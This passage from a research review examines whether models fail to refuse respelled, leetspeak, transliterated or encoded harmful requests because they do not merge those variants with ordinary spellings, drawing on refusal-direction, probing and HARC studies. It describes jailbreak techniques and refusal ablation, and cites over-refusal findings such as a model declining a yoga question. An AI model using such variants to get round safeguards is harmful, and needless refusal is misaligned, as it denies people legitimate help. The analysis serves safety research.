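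The study also reports that performance drops more on tasks with short written answers than on multiple-choice tasks, the opposite of what Zheng and colleagues found. That holds for Llama with random splits, but with single-character splits, Gemma lost 16–18% on the written tasks and 19–27% on the multiple-choice ones. The type of answer therefore doesn't seem to have a consistent effect.

Training Qwen3-8B on many splits of the same English questions raised its accuracy in all the languages but hardly narrowed the gap between default and random splits. In the best version, accuracy rose from 78.3% to 81.8% with default splits and from 71.8% to 74.8% with random ones.

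### Tokens that models barely saw in training

The default split of a string can itself cause errors when it produces a token the model rarely saw in training. Developers build a tokenizer separately from the model and often from different text. A string can be common enough in the tokenizer's text to get its own token but hardly occur in the model's training text, so the token's embedding stays close to its random starting point. *Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024), the first systematic search for such tokens, calls them under-trained, though they are popularly known as "glitch tokens". In 2023, for example, GPT-4 could not repeat " davidjl" with its leading space and wrote "jndl" or "JDL" instead. The token may come from the name of a Reddit user with over 160,000 posts in a counting forum (Willison, 2023). DeepSeek's V3 and R1 models had similar trouble with " Nameeee" (Willison,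 2025).

Current open models still have such tokens. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to repeat every token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters. The share of tokens that failed at least one test ranged from 11.9% in Qwen3.8-27B to 19.5% in Mistral-7B, with Gemma 4 and GLM-4.7 in between. These percentages overstate how many tokens are under-trained, because between 15% and 29% of the failures were in counting alone, which is hard for models even with common words.

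A different split usually solves the problem. When the researchers asked about "fortawesome", which is a single under-trained token, the model described a game about building forts. For "fort awesome", it correctly described a library of icons. Tang and colleagues left the text unchanged and replaced each bad token with the sequence of normal tokens that worked best in trial questions. On average, 85% of the failing tokens then passed all three tests. The models could already process these strings, but the default tokens didn't give them access to the information they had learned.

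The number of tokens fixed depends heavily on the split. Undoing only the last merge fixed 38–44% of the tokens in three models, and splitting them into single characters fixed at most 54%. Deleting the merges that produce bad tokens from the tokenizer changed how it split many normal words. "Infrastructure", for example, is normally a single token formed from the bad token "rastructure". After the deletion, it was split into three tokens, and Qwen3.8-27B failed the tests on it. In total, 6.5% of that model's previously normal tokens now failed. So even this 2026 model doesn't reliably treat an unfamiliar split of a familiar word as the same word, at least on tasks that require exact spelling.

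Another way to find under-trained tokens is to look for outliers in the model's weights. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) flags tokens that score more than two standard deviations below the average, which are 4.9% of the vocabulary for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B and 3.9% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. But in any bell-shaped distribution, 2.3% of values are that low. In addition, the lowest-scoring tokens in GPT-OSS-120B are reserved entries that stand for no text, so no user could type them.

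Evidence about the strongest closed models is thin. Tang and colleagues cite *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026) as a report of a glitch in Claude Opus 5, but it describes strange replies to the unfinished prompt "see the below" followed by a dash. Its author thinks the model fills in the missing text, an explanation that doesn't involve a badly trained token. For GPT-5, Tang and colleagues cite Finke's *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data* (2025), which draws conclusions from the lengths of the embeddings in OpenAI's open model. One reader objected that many factors affect those lengths.

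### Counting letters

Failure to count letters looks like a clear case of merging too far. A model that can explain what a strawberry is but can't count the r's in "strawberry" seems to have lost the word's spelling.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the form is really lost. Llama, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 models with 2 to 9 billion parameters completed sentences such as "The number of p's in apple is". The right answer was 1, 2 or 3 equally often, so guessing would score 33%, and most models scored close to that. The base versions of Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama's answers were spread almost evenly.

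Yet linear probes could read the count from the residual stream at the word's last token with over 80% accuracy in most layers, even for words they had not seen in training. They also worked when the model's own answer was wrong. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy was somewhat lower at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Some of the probes' success may come from word length, since longer words tend to contain more of any letter.

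To see where the answer goes wrong, the researchers applied the output embeddings to the residual stream at each layer, as if that layer were the last. They then calculated the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{model's answer}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

In Qwen2.5-3B, the attention heads of the last layer widened this gap by about 9 percentage points, and the last two MLPs widened it by 4 and 8 points. In Llama-3.2-3B, almost all of the widening came from the last MLP, which added about 7.5 points. Datta and colleagues conclude that these late components suppress the correct answer.

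This measurement doesn't support that conclusion. It used about 100 examples, all of which the model got wrong, so a gap between the model's first choice and the alternatives had to appear somewhere. The last layers might widen that gap for correct answers too. Activation patching gave more direct evidence, but only for one late attention head in Qwen2.5-3B. Replacing this head's output with its output from a prompt that the model had handled well made the correct answer *less* likely.

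The probes show that most of the information about letters survives, so these errors come mainly from models failing to use it. Splitting words into single characters helped only a little in Zheng and colleagues' test, which fits this explanation. Llama-3.1-8B still miscounted more than a quarter of the time when it received every letter separately.

Results on counting the length of a word are harder to interpret. Larni, Nahed and colleagues (2026), in *SyntaxBench*, tested open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token English words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. They attribute the errors to tokens that hide several letters, noting that random strings, whose tokens are shorter, were easier at every token count. But if hidden letters were the main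 problem, single-token words should be hardest. Words with more tokens are also longer, and a random string is usually shorter than an English word with the same number of tokens, so length could explain both patterns.

Reasoning nearly solves letter counting in stronger models. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a smaller model from each company. Each answered five questions 100 times. Overall accuracy was 80.3% with reasoning off and 99.3% with it on. GPT-5.4's accuracy at counting the w's in the invented word "waspbewwy" rose from 0% to 100% with reasoning. It can't have memorized the spelling of an invented word, so it must still have had information about the letters. The two Claude models made no mistakes in either setting, but even with reasoning off they usually spelled the word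 out in their visible answers, which GPT-5.4 rarely did.

Some errors may still be true cases of merging too far. In late 2025, Rabe and colleagues found that leading models could count the r's in "strawberry" but made mistakes on slight variations. Gemini failed when they added a parenthesis and an extra "r" to the word. It may have treated the misspelling as the usual word and counted that word's letters. It could also have repeated a memorized answer, since Rabe and colleagues found signs that developers had trained recent models on this question. No one seems to have directly measured how often models make this kind of error with capitals, such as confusing `user` with `User`.

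### How the kinds of variant compare

No study has compared all kinds of variant in the same models. The table ranks the variants from best to worst by how reliably models seem to recover the word, and shows which parts of the ranking come from direct comparisons.

| Kind of variant | Evidence | Basis for its place |
|---|---|---|
| Leading space, common word | Both forms are frequent tokens in similar contexts | Inference |
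| Initial or full capitals, common word | One vector turns thousands of words into their capitalized forms; answers in capitals don't lower accuracy | Measured against alternating capitals, otherwise inference |
| Unusual split into a few pieces | Models keep 73–93% of their English scores | Measured against single characters and misspellings |
| Single characters | Models keep 62–91% of their English scores | Measured against random splits |
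| Misspelling | Llama-2-7B recovers about half as many words as with random splits | Measured against random splits, otherwise inference |
| Alternating capitals | Accuracy falls by up to 29 points when only the correct option changes | Measured against full capitals, otherwise inference |
| Under-trained token | Most of these strings work better when split differently | Measured against other splits of the same string, otherwise inference |

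The middle of the ranking is the least certain. A single typo usually does little harm to a sentence because the other words are intact, but the single-character experiments alter every word. Misspellings rank lower because a model recovers fewer of the affected *words*. Alternating capitals might belong higher, since the models may have avoided the altered option only because it looked odd.

The language can matter more than the kind of variant. Llama-3.1-8B loses more performance when words are split randomly across 27 languages than when English words are split into single characters. The table omits words written in another script because the best evidence on them comes from transliterated requests, where the results reflect refusals as well as word recognition.

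Almost none of this has been tested directly on the strongest current models, because outside researchers can usually choose how a word is split only in open models. Larger models tend to cope better. In Ghosh and Jyothi's reading test, the loss from random splits shrank from 14.6% in Qwen3-4B to 10.8% in Qwen3-14B, and Tang and colleagues found fewer failing tokens in Llama-3.1-70B (12.4%) than in the 8B version (17.2%). If the trend continues, the strongest models should merge splits and misspellings better than any model in the table. They may improve more slowly on under-trained tokens, since even a larger model learns little about a token that hardly ever appears in its training text.

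## The argument that unmerged variants explain bypassed refusals

A model that refuses a request in ordinary spelling sometimes answers the same request in an altered form. Models also often fail to merge altered forms of a word with the usual one, so it is natural to suspect that failed merging causes the missing refusals. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The model learned to refuse mostly from requests in ordinary spelling.
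2. An altered request puts the model in a different internal state at the point where it decides whether to refuse.
3. This difference keeps the model from refusing.
4. The model still recovers enough of the meaning to give a useful answer.

If all four hold, better merging should bring the refusals back.

### Refusals learned from ordinary text

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons why safety training fails. The first is that the goals of being helpful and of refusing can conflict. The second, which they call mismatched generalization, is the basis of the argument here. A model learns to read from a huge and varied collection of text but learns to refuse from a much narrower one, so it can follow some requests that are too unusual for its refusals to cover.

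Wei and colleagues tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic from the outside and acknowledge that their confirmation is indirect. Refusal training probably contains few oddly spelled requests, but the refusals it teaches may still generalize to them. When Schäfer and colleagues fine-tuned a model on one copy of each token, the new skill carried over almost completely to the other copy. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) reports that models share a refusal mechanism across languages, whose words differ far more than "now" and "Now". *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that base models already refuse some requests, so part of the behaviour may come from ordinary training text, which includes typos.

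Even if the premise about training is true, it does little to establish whether a refusal carries over to a variant. That depends on how the variant affects the model's internal state.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found a simple way to locate refusal inside a model. They ran 13 open chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the residual stream at the tokens that follow the instruction, which belong to the chat format and mark the end of the user's turn. For layer $l$ and position $i$, they then subtracted one average from the other:

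$$r_i^{(l)} = \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmful}}} h_i^{(l)}(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|D_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x \in D_{\text{harmless}}} h_i^{(l)}(x)$$

This "difference in means" gives one candidate for each layer and position. For each model, the researchers kept the candidate that best controlled refusal on other prompts with the fewest side effects.

Removing this direction from every layer and position made the models stop refusing many harmful requests, and adding it at a single layer made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga could be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

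The refusal direction makes it possible to say more exactly what the argument requires. Let $\delta$ be the difference between a model's state for an altered request and its state for the ordinary one, and let $\hat r$ be the refusal direction scaled to length 1. The altered request then changes the strength of the refusal signal by

$$\hat r^{\top}\delta$$

Only the part of $\delta$ along $\hat r$ matters for refusal. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, a difference in a random direction typically has about 1/64 of its length along any given direction. An altered request could therefore have a very different internal representation and still trigger a refusal. The low similarities that Dillitzer and colleagues measured for words in alternating case are not, by themselves, evidence that refusals will fail.

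The refusal direction points from the model's average internal state on harmless requests to its average state on harmful ones. A variant that makes a harmful request look harmless therefore moves the state in almost the opposite direction.

The altered words are inside the request, but the refusal signal appears at the tokens after it, so the difference also has to reach those tokens. If the early layers have already merged a variant with its usual form, attention heads will copy nearly the same information to those tokens.

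### More than one direction

Later work found that a single direction does not fully describe refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) searched for directions with an optimization procedure instead of taking a difference in means. They found cones of refusal directions with up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. A cone here is the set of all weighted sums of a few perpendicular directions, with no negative weights. Directions sampled from these cones can control refusal, though some work less well as the number of dimensions grows.

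Perpendicular directions can still be parts of one mechanism, because later layers mix them. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore used a stricter test, in which removing one direction must leave the other's cosine similarity with the model's state unchanged in every layer. Several directions passed. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together weakened refusal further, which suggests that their effects on refusal are partly separate.

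Joad and colleagues compared directions for 11 categories of refusal, including harmful requests, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't do. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs had a cosine similarity of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of the directions had much the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The refusals differed mainly in style, with some directions producing moral objections and others short expressions of confusion.

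Removing a direction was more selective. In three models, removing the direction for one category usually stopped fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a mixed set of prompts, while removing a direction made from examples of all 11 categories stopped 70–87%. The mixed direction had an advantage because its examples covered every category in the test, but the gap is large.

For surface variants, this means that the signal along one refusal direction, whether weak or normal, doesn't prove whether refusal has failed or worked. A model may also decline a garbled request because it doesn't understand the text. Someone counting refusals could easily mistake this for a refusal on grounds of harm, though the two have different directions inside the model.

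### How can a model miss the harm and still answer?

The premises about the internal difference and the useful answer are hard to reconcile. A model writes its answer from the same internal states that determine whether it refuses. A useful answer should require those states to contain the meaning of the request, but if they do, the model should refuse.

One possible explanation is that the model identifies a request's topic but not its harmful purpose. For instance, it might identify that a request is about medicines but not that the user wants to misuse them. This could happen if the altered word is the one that makes the request harmful, since the rest of the sentence still indicates the topic. The answer should then be relevant but mostly harmless. A more worrying possibility is that the model recovers every detail without detecting that the details together are dangerous.

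The model may also recover the meaning too late. For most split words, it seems unlikely that this happens in too late a layer, because Busigin and Pinter found that Llama-2-7B assembles even six-token words by about layer 6. Joad and colleagues chose layers 12 and 16 to intervene on refusal in Llama 3 8B, which has as many layers as Llama-2-7B. Late recovery is more plausible for text in single letters, since Llama-3.2-3B recovers many such words only in its middle and later layers. A model may also begin to comply before it has worked out the request, and then continue as it began.

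The third possibility is that the model recognizes the meaning of the altered request, including the harm, early enough to refuse, but this doesn't trigger a refusal. Refusal training may have linked refusals to the internal states that ordinary requests produce, and the state produced by an altered request may lack whatever triggers a refusal. This is the purest form of mismatched generalization. Failed merging would then mean that the variants are merged well enough for the model to understand the request but not well enough for it to refuse.

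All three accounts assume that the model gives a useful answer, but often it doesn't. *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs* (2026) tested five open models on 2,100 prompts in seven kinds of unusual form. When the prompts replaced letters with digits or were encoded, harmful answers almost disappeared and the models failed to understand much more often. The models still largely understood prompts with emoji or invisible characters, and the effect on harmful answers varied by model. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) also reports that none of its models could decode one common cipher. In such cases the model fails to refuse because it hasn't understood the prompt, which leaves nothing for the three accounts to explain.

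This also affects what one should expect from better models. The chance of a harmful answer is a product:

$$P(\text{harmful answer}) = P(\text{understands}) \times P(\text{answers harmfully} \mid \text{understands})$$

Better merging makes a model more likely to understand an altered request. If the argument is right, it also makes the model more likely to refuse the harmful requests it understands, because refusals carry over to more variants. Suppose, as a toy case, that a model understands a share $u$ of altered harmful requests and refuses the same share of those it understands. The chance of a harmful answer is then $u(1-u)$, which is highest when $u$ is one half. A model that merges variants moderately well could therefore be more vulnerable than one that merges them badly. Wei and colleagues warn that scale can make mismatched generalization worse, which fits the rising half of this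 curve. Whether the risk eventually falls depends on whether refusals keep pace with understanding.

### Harmfulness and refusal are separate

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) present evidence that a model has separate signals for "this is harmful" and "I should refuse". If it had only one signal for both, the idea that refusal can fail to track a request's meaning would make little sense. They compared the model's state at the last token of the instruction with its state at the last token of the whole prompt, after the chat-format tokens. They chose these positions because models refuse much less when the chat-format tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal often forms there.

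The model's errors are the informative cases. Harmful requests that the model answered still clustered with other harmful requests at the end of the instruction, but with accepted requests at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that it refused clustered with other harmless requests at the end of the instruction, but with refused requests at the end of the prompt. So the earlier position seems to encode whether a request is harmful, and the later one whether the model is about to refuse it.

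Zhao and colleagues then computed a harmfulness direction from a difference in means at the end of the instruction. To show that it differs from the refusal direction, they appended a question to harmless instructions, asking the model to answer "Certainly" or "No" to whether the instruction could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

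The second result is the weaker evidence. A reader of Zhao and colleagues' blog post pointed out that answering "No" to this question isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may work shallowly, by making refusal words more likely. If so, it would push the model towards "No" however the model judged the instruction, and the test couldn't show that its judgement had stayed the same. The change to "Certainly" doesn't have this problem.

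Other studies have found that a model can recognize content without refusing. *SafeDepth* (2026) reports that, in models that skip some of their layers, a probe at layer 16 identified harmful requests with an AUROC of 0.946. In two examples, the probe clearly detected the harm, but changing whether the model skipped a single later layer reversed whether the final answer was safe. *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) examined 13 cases in which a model refused a prompt but answered a version that first questioned the prompt's central statement and then affirmed it. The affirmation restored the model's endorsement of the statement but not its refusal. Restoring the remaining internal difference between the two versions brought back the refusal in 12 cases. Because one version was refused and the other answered, that difference probably included the refusal signal itself. The experiment therefore shows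 that the signal was missing but does not explain why it was missing.

None of these experiments used surface variants. They show that a model can recognize harm and still fail to refuse, as the account of unattached refusal requires, but not that this happens when someone respells a word.

### Coupling the two signals

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B to link harmfulness with refusal. In Llama, the directions for the two are most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers, so a request can activate one without the other.

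At layer 27, Chua and colleagues found three patterns in requests that had bypassed the model's refusals. Requests inside a role-play activated the harmfulness direction but not the refusal direction, as expected if refusal isn't attached to the meaning. Requests hidden in computer code activated neither, as expected if the harmful meaning is lost. Reworded requests activated the refusal direction but not the harmfulness direction, and the model answered anyway. This last pattern fits none of the accounts, which is another sign that a single direction doesn't decide the outcome.

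Chua and colleagues also looked at the model's states while it was writing its answer. Both signals were strong for the role-play and reworded requests and moderate for the requests in code. They conclude that models recognize harmful content while producing it, even when they failed to recognize the request. This may not support the idea that meaning arrives too late, because by then the harmful text is in the model's own answer, usually in ordinary words. The model may be recognizing what it has just written, without ever having recovered the meaning of the request.

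HARC (short for Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling) fine-tunes a model so that harmful requests activate both directions. Let $p_{\text{harm}}$ be the cosine similarity between the state at the end of the instruction and the harmfulness direction, and let $p_{\text{ref}}$ be the same for the state after the instruction and the refusal direction. For a harmful request, the training penalty is

$$L = \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

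The penalty disappears once both similarities reach the margin $m$. For harmless requests, training pushes both towards zero or below. A similar penalty applies to the first 32 tokens of the answer. Two more terms train the model to write refusals and keep its answers to harmless requests close to the original ones.

The table compares the results with ordinary refusal training on the same data. All figures are percentages.

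| | Llama: original | Ordinary training | HARC | Qwen: original | Ordinary training | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers, average of four kinds of attack | 43.0 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 63.2 | 25.7 | 13.3 |
| Harmful answers, requests hidden in code | 35.0 | 45.5 | 29.0 | 41.7 | 50.5 | 34.0 |
| Harmless prompts refused (XSTest) | 10.9 | 23.9 | 3.5 | 9.1 | 33.9 | 2.6 |
| Average score on five ability tests | 66.8 | 64.7 | 67.0 | 71.4 | 63.0 | 71.7 |

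HARC does better overall, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of coupling because ordinary training also lacked the term that protects answers to harmless requests. That difference could account for much of the gap in unnecessary refusals. Versions of HARC that applied the penalty only to the prompt or only to the answer reduced harmful answers about as much as the full version, so the results don't show that recognition during the answer is essential for safety.

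The exception in the second row matters most for surface variants, since a request hidden in code is the closest of the four attacks to a respelled one. HARC reduced harmful answers to these requests by only 6 to 8 percentage points, and their internal states stayed close to those of harmless requests. Chua and colleagues explain that there was hardly any harmfulness signal to amplify, and that the penalty therefore had almost no gradient, meaning that it gave training almost nothing to work with. The second part of this can't be right for the penalty as they define it. The gradient of the cosine similarity between a state $h$ and a direction $v$ has length

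$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between them, so it is largest when the two are at right angles. A simpler explanation is that the harmful training requests apparently didn't include any hidden in code, and what the model learned from ordinary requests didn't carry over. That would be mismatched generalization again, this time in the repair.

Among the original models, the larger ones were more vulnerable. Llama-3.1-70B gave harmful answers to 68.8% of the requests in code, about twice the rate of the 8B version. HARC lowered the 70B model's rate to 24.2%. Chua and colleagues attribute its higher starting rate to better understanding of such prompts, which would put these models on the rising half of the curve.

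### Telling the accounts apart

A refusal rate cannot distinguish between the three accounts, because all of them predict that it will fall. It can even hide a failure. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) therefore pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same theme and measures the gap

$$\Delta = r_{\text{harmful}} - r_{\text{harmless}}$$

between their refusal rates. If a model refuses 60% of both kinds in altered form, the gap is zero, and the model is probably reacting to the odd form and not to the harm. The study also includes a version in which the instructions about the encoding surround unaltered text, so that it doesn't blame the encoding for an effect of the instructions.

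A probe for harmfulness is more informative, provided it works on altered text, and there is some evidence that it can. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes a model that was taught to read unfamiliar ciphers. An existing probe for biological harm then worked on encoded requests without being retrained. At least in that case, the model recovered a request's harmfulness along with its meaning, which counts against the idea that models often recover one without the other. But the model had practised on whole conversations in each cipher, which gives it a much better chance of building normal representations than a few odd spellings do.

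Probes can also mislead. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026), a study of content guards, warns that they can respond to the length of a text, for example. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) found that in 71 of 75 training runs, readings along the harmfulness direction depended largely on the instruction's last token. Respelling the last word changes that token, so the reading could change even if the model's judgement of the request stayed the same. A fair test would leave the end of the request unchanged.

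The most practical test is to have the model decode the text before it answers. *Recoverable but Unused* (Bin Safi, 2026) found that this restores many refusals of transliterated requests, but each account predicts some improvement. The test is more informative when researchers also check what the decoded text contains and whether the harmfulness signal was present before decoding. The table gives each account's predictions and includes, for comparison, a request the model never understood.

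| Account | Harmfulness probe at the end of the request | Refusal direction after the request | Content of the answer | Effect of decoding the text first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The topic survives but the harm is lost | Low | Low, as for a harmless request | On topic, but usually general or harmless | Refusal returns only if the decoded text includes what made the request harmful |
| The meaning arrives too late | Low in the layers that decide on refusal, higher in later layers or during the answer | Low at first, possibly rising during the answer | Vague at the start, then more specific, perhaps with a refusal partway through | Refusal returns, because the model has the meaning before it starts to answer |
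| The meaning is there but refusal isn't attached | High | Low despite the high harmfulness reading | Specific and harmful from the start | Refusal returns, though the harmfulness reading hardly changes |
| For comparison: the model doesn't understand | Low | Low, or a signal for unclear requests | Off topic, unusable or a request for clarification | Little change, unless the model can decode the text when asked |

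## Respelled and transliterated requests: is the meaning lost or left unused?

Bin Safi tested whether models that fail to refuse rewritten requests have lost the meaning or have it and don't act on it. The study used ten open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, and 200 harmful requests from AdvBench, a common English test set, each in six written forms. Three are the ordinary forms of Arabic, Hindi and English, and the other three are rewritings:

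| Ordinary form | Rewriting | Harmless example | Reason for including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | Arabizi, an informal spelling in Latin letters and digits | mar7aba ("hello") | People really write this way |
| Hindi in Devanagari script | ITRANS, a fixed mapping to Latin letters | namaste | The correct conversion is known exactly |
| English | Leetspeak, with digits for some letters | h3llo | The language stays the same |

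Failures on Leetspeak can't come from a poor knowledge of English. Bin Safi also argues that failures on ITRANS can't come from a lack of romanized Hindi in the training data, because a model could derive the mapping from the script. This argument is less convincing, because a model may never have learned a mapping it rarely saw, even a regular one.

### What the models wrote instead of refusing

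Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, sorted all 12,000 responses into four groups. Its labels for whether a response dealt with the actual request matched those of human annotators in 87.5% to 95.5% of cases, depending on the language. The table shows percentages averaged over the ten models.

| Response | Arabic | Arabizi | Devanagari | ITRANS | English | Leetspeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 93.2 | 25.4 | 92.5 | 31.8 | 98.0 | 47.8 |
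| Stays on topic | 5.6 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Is off topic | 1.2 | 64.2 | 1.4 | 57.5 | 0.1 | 51.8 |
| Is unusable | 0.1 | 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Off-topic text was the most common outcome for all three rewritings. Anyone who measured only refusals would wrongly count these responses as successful bypasses.

An on-topic response can still be harmless, for example if it gives a general safety warning, so a judge from another model family checked the 548 on-topic responses for specific, usable harmful content. It found such content in 116 of them, or 1.0% of all responses. The highest rate for any model was 4.5% with rewritten requests and 5.0% with ordinary ones. Based on the figures for each model, 50 of the 116 harmful responses followed rewritten requests and 66 followed ordinary ones. So in these models, rewriting removed most refusals without making harmful answers more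 common.

The responses were at most 96 tokens long, so the test may have missed harmful text that would have come later. In a smaller test with up to 256 tokens, 1.5% of the responses to rewritten requests were harmful, and no model exceeded 4.0% with any rewriting.

### Why refusals can't measure understanding

Researchers often estimate understanding from engagement, the share of responses that either answer or refuse the actual request. This counts every refusal as proof that the model understood, so the measure is partly circular when used to test whether models refuse the requests they understand.

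Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm. Zbib, Bazzi and Mohanna (2026), in *Arabic Safety Alignment as Selective Refusal*, tested five models that handle Arabic on harmful and harmless Arabizi requests. Llama 3 8B refused 83.8% of the harmful ones but also 49.6% of the harmless ones. ALLaM, a model built for Arabic, refused 70.0% and 45.0%. Many of these refusals must have been reactions to something else, such as the unfamiliar spelling.

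Measuring engagement can also underestimate understanding, because a model that understands a request may still write about something else. Bin Safi therefore used two tests in which the model doesn't respond to the request.

### Testing recovery without a response

In the transliteration test, the model rewrites an ITRANS text in Devanagari, and a program compares the result with the correct text, character by character. The model passes if the similarity is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Five of six models passed on more than 97% of requests, but this threshold is lenient, and their average similarity ranged from 0.77 to 0.93. A model can also convert letters without understanding the text. Gemma-2-2B passed on every request but engaged with only 6% of them.

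The multiple-choice test is closer to a test of meaning. The model receives a rewritten request and four possible meanings in ordinary script, labelled A to D. The three wrong options are other harmful requests, chosen for their similar wording. Bin Safi looked only at the probabilities the model gave to the four letters, so the model could not refuse.

Small models tend to favour certain answer letters whatever the options are. Gemma-3-1B, for instance, chose B in only 2 of 180 questions. Each question therefore appeared four times, with the correct option in each position once. The models also had to pick out an exact copy of a text from four options more than 90% of the time. Bin Safi discarded the 6 of 18 combinations of model and script that failed this check.

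In the remaining 12 combinations, the models chose the right meaning 42.0% to 97.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. These recovery scores were 22.0 to 80.5 percentage points higher than the rates at which the models engaged with the same requests. The largest gap was for Qwen3-4B, which identified the meaning of 96.5% of ITRANS requests but engaged with 16.0%.

A romanized request sounds like its original, so a model could match the two by sound rather than meaning. To prevent this, Bin Safi repeated the test for Arabizi and ITRANS with the options in English. Recovery scores fell to between 47.0% and 75.5%, but were still 15.0 to 53.5 points above engagement.

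### How large is the gap after allowing for guesses?

Comparing recovery directly with engagement exaggerates the gap, because a model that understands nothing still scores 25% on four options and could have an engagement of zero. Suppose that a model either recognizes a request or guesses at random. If $k$ is the share it recognizes, its score is $s = k + (1-k)/4$, so

$$k = \frac{s - 0.25}{0.75}$$

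The table applies this correction to the results with English options. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Arabizi: recognized | Engagement | ITRANS: recognized | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42 | 4 | 58 | 16 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51 | 10 | 67 | 22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 51 | 16 | 61 | 28 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 41 | 32 | 49 | 44 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34 | 20 | 29 | 32 |

The gap is still 33 to 45 points for the three Qwen models. For Gemma and Llama, it ranges from slightly below zero to 14 points. Such small differences mean little with only 50 requests per test. So the finding that models can recover much more than they use is solid for the Qwen models but doubtful for the other two.

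Even the corrected figures may be too high. A model needs to understand only one distinctive word to choose among four requests, and partial clues can help it rule out options. The options also include the right answer, and comparing a strange string with a candidate meaning is easier than working out the meaning from the string alone, as the model must when it simply receives the request.

### Does understanding lead to refusal?

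Bin Safi also compared individual requests. Models refused 18.0% of the rewritten requests whose meaning they had identified in the test and 8.1% of the others. The refusal rate was about twice as high when models had identified the meaning, but they still did not refuse 82% of those requests.

*Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) points out that rewriting a request affects whether a model understands it, so an analysis of only the understood requests covers a different set from the original one. For example, the requests a model still understands after rewriting may be those with the most recognizable words, and models may refuse such requests more readily even when they aren't rewritten.

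Across the ten models, those that engaged more with harmless Arabizi requests also tended to refuse more of the harmful ones (a correlation of 0.96). Together with the earlier result, this suggests that refusal depends on what a model understands when it processes a request normally, and that multiple-choice performance is a poor guide to that understanding.

Bin Safi similarly concludes that models can recover the meaning on demand but fail to do so during normal generation. The word "unused" in the paper's title, *Recoverable but Unused*, can therefore mislead. The results show that the model has the knowledge to work out the meaning but usually doesn't apply it. They don't show that the model has already worked out the meaning and that its refusal mechanism fails to respond to it. The many off-topic answers fit this explanation better than they fit any in which the model understands the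 request and complies.

A more direct test would look for a harmfulness signal at the end of the rewritten request, as Zhao and colleagues did for ordinary requests. Bin Safi doesn't report one. In an exploratory analysis of a few small models, *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) found that the harm signal collapsed under heavy encodings the models couldn't decode.

### Decoding the request first

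If models don't work out the meaning on their own, asking them to do so should bring refusals back. Bin Safi tested this on five models, with 50 requests for each of the three rewritings. Each model first converted the request to ordinary script, then received its own conversion as a new request.

Bin Safi measured how far decoding the requests restored refusals. In the best result, Gemma-3-4B refused 34% of requests in ITRANS, 86% after decoding and 100% in Devanagari, so decoding closed 79% of the 66-point gap. Decoding increased refusals in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and rewriting, left them unchanged in one and decreased them in three.

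The averages over the five models differ greatly between rewritings:

| Rewriting | Refusal: rewritten | Refusal: decoded first | Refusal: ordinary form | Similarity of decoding to the correct text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRANS | 33% | 67% | 93% | 0.90 |
| Leetspeak | 51% | 59% | 99% | 0.78 |
| Arabizi | 22% | 24% | 93% | 0.65 |

Decoding helped a lot with ITRANS, which follows fixed rules. It hardly helped with Arabizi, where the same spelling can stand for different words. When a model decoded a harmful word as a harmless one, it answered the harmless request. At most 2% of the responses to decoded Arabizi contained specific harmful content.

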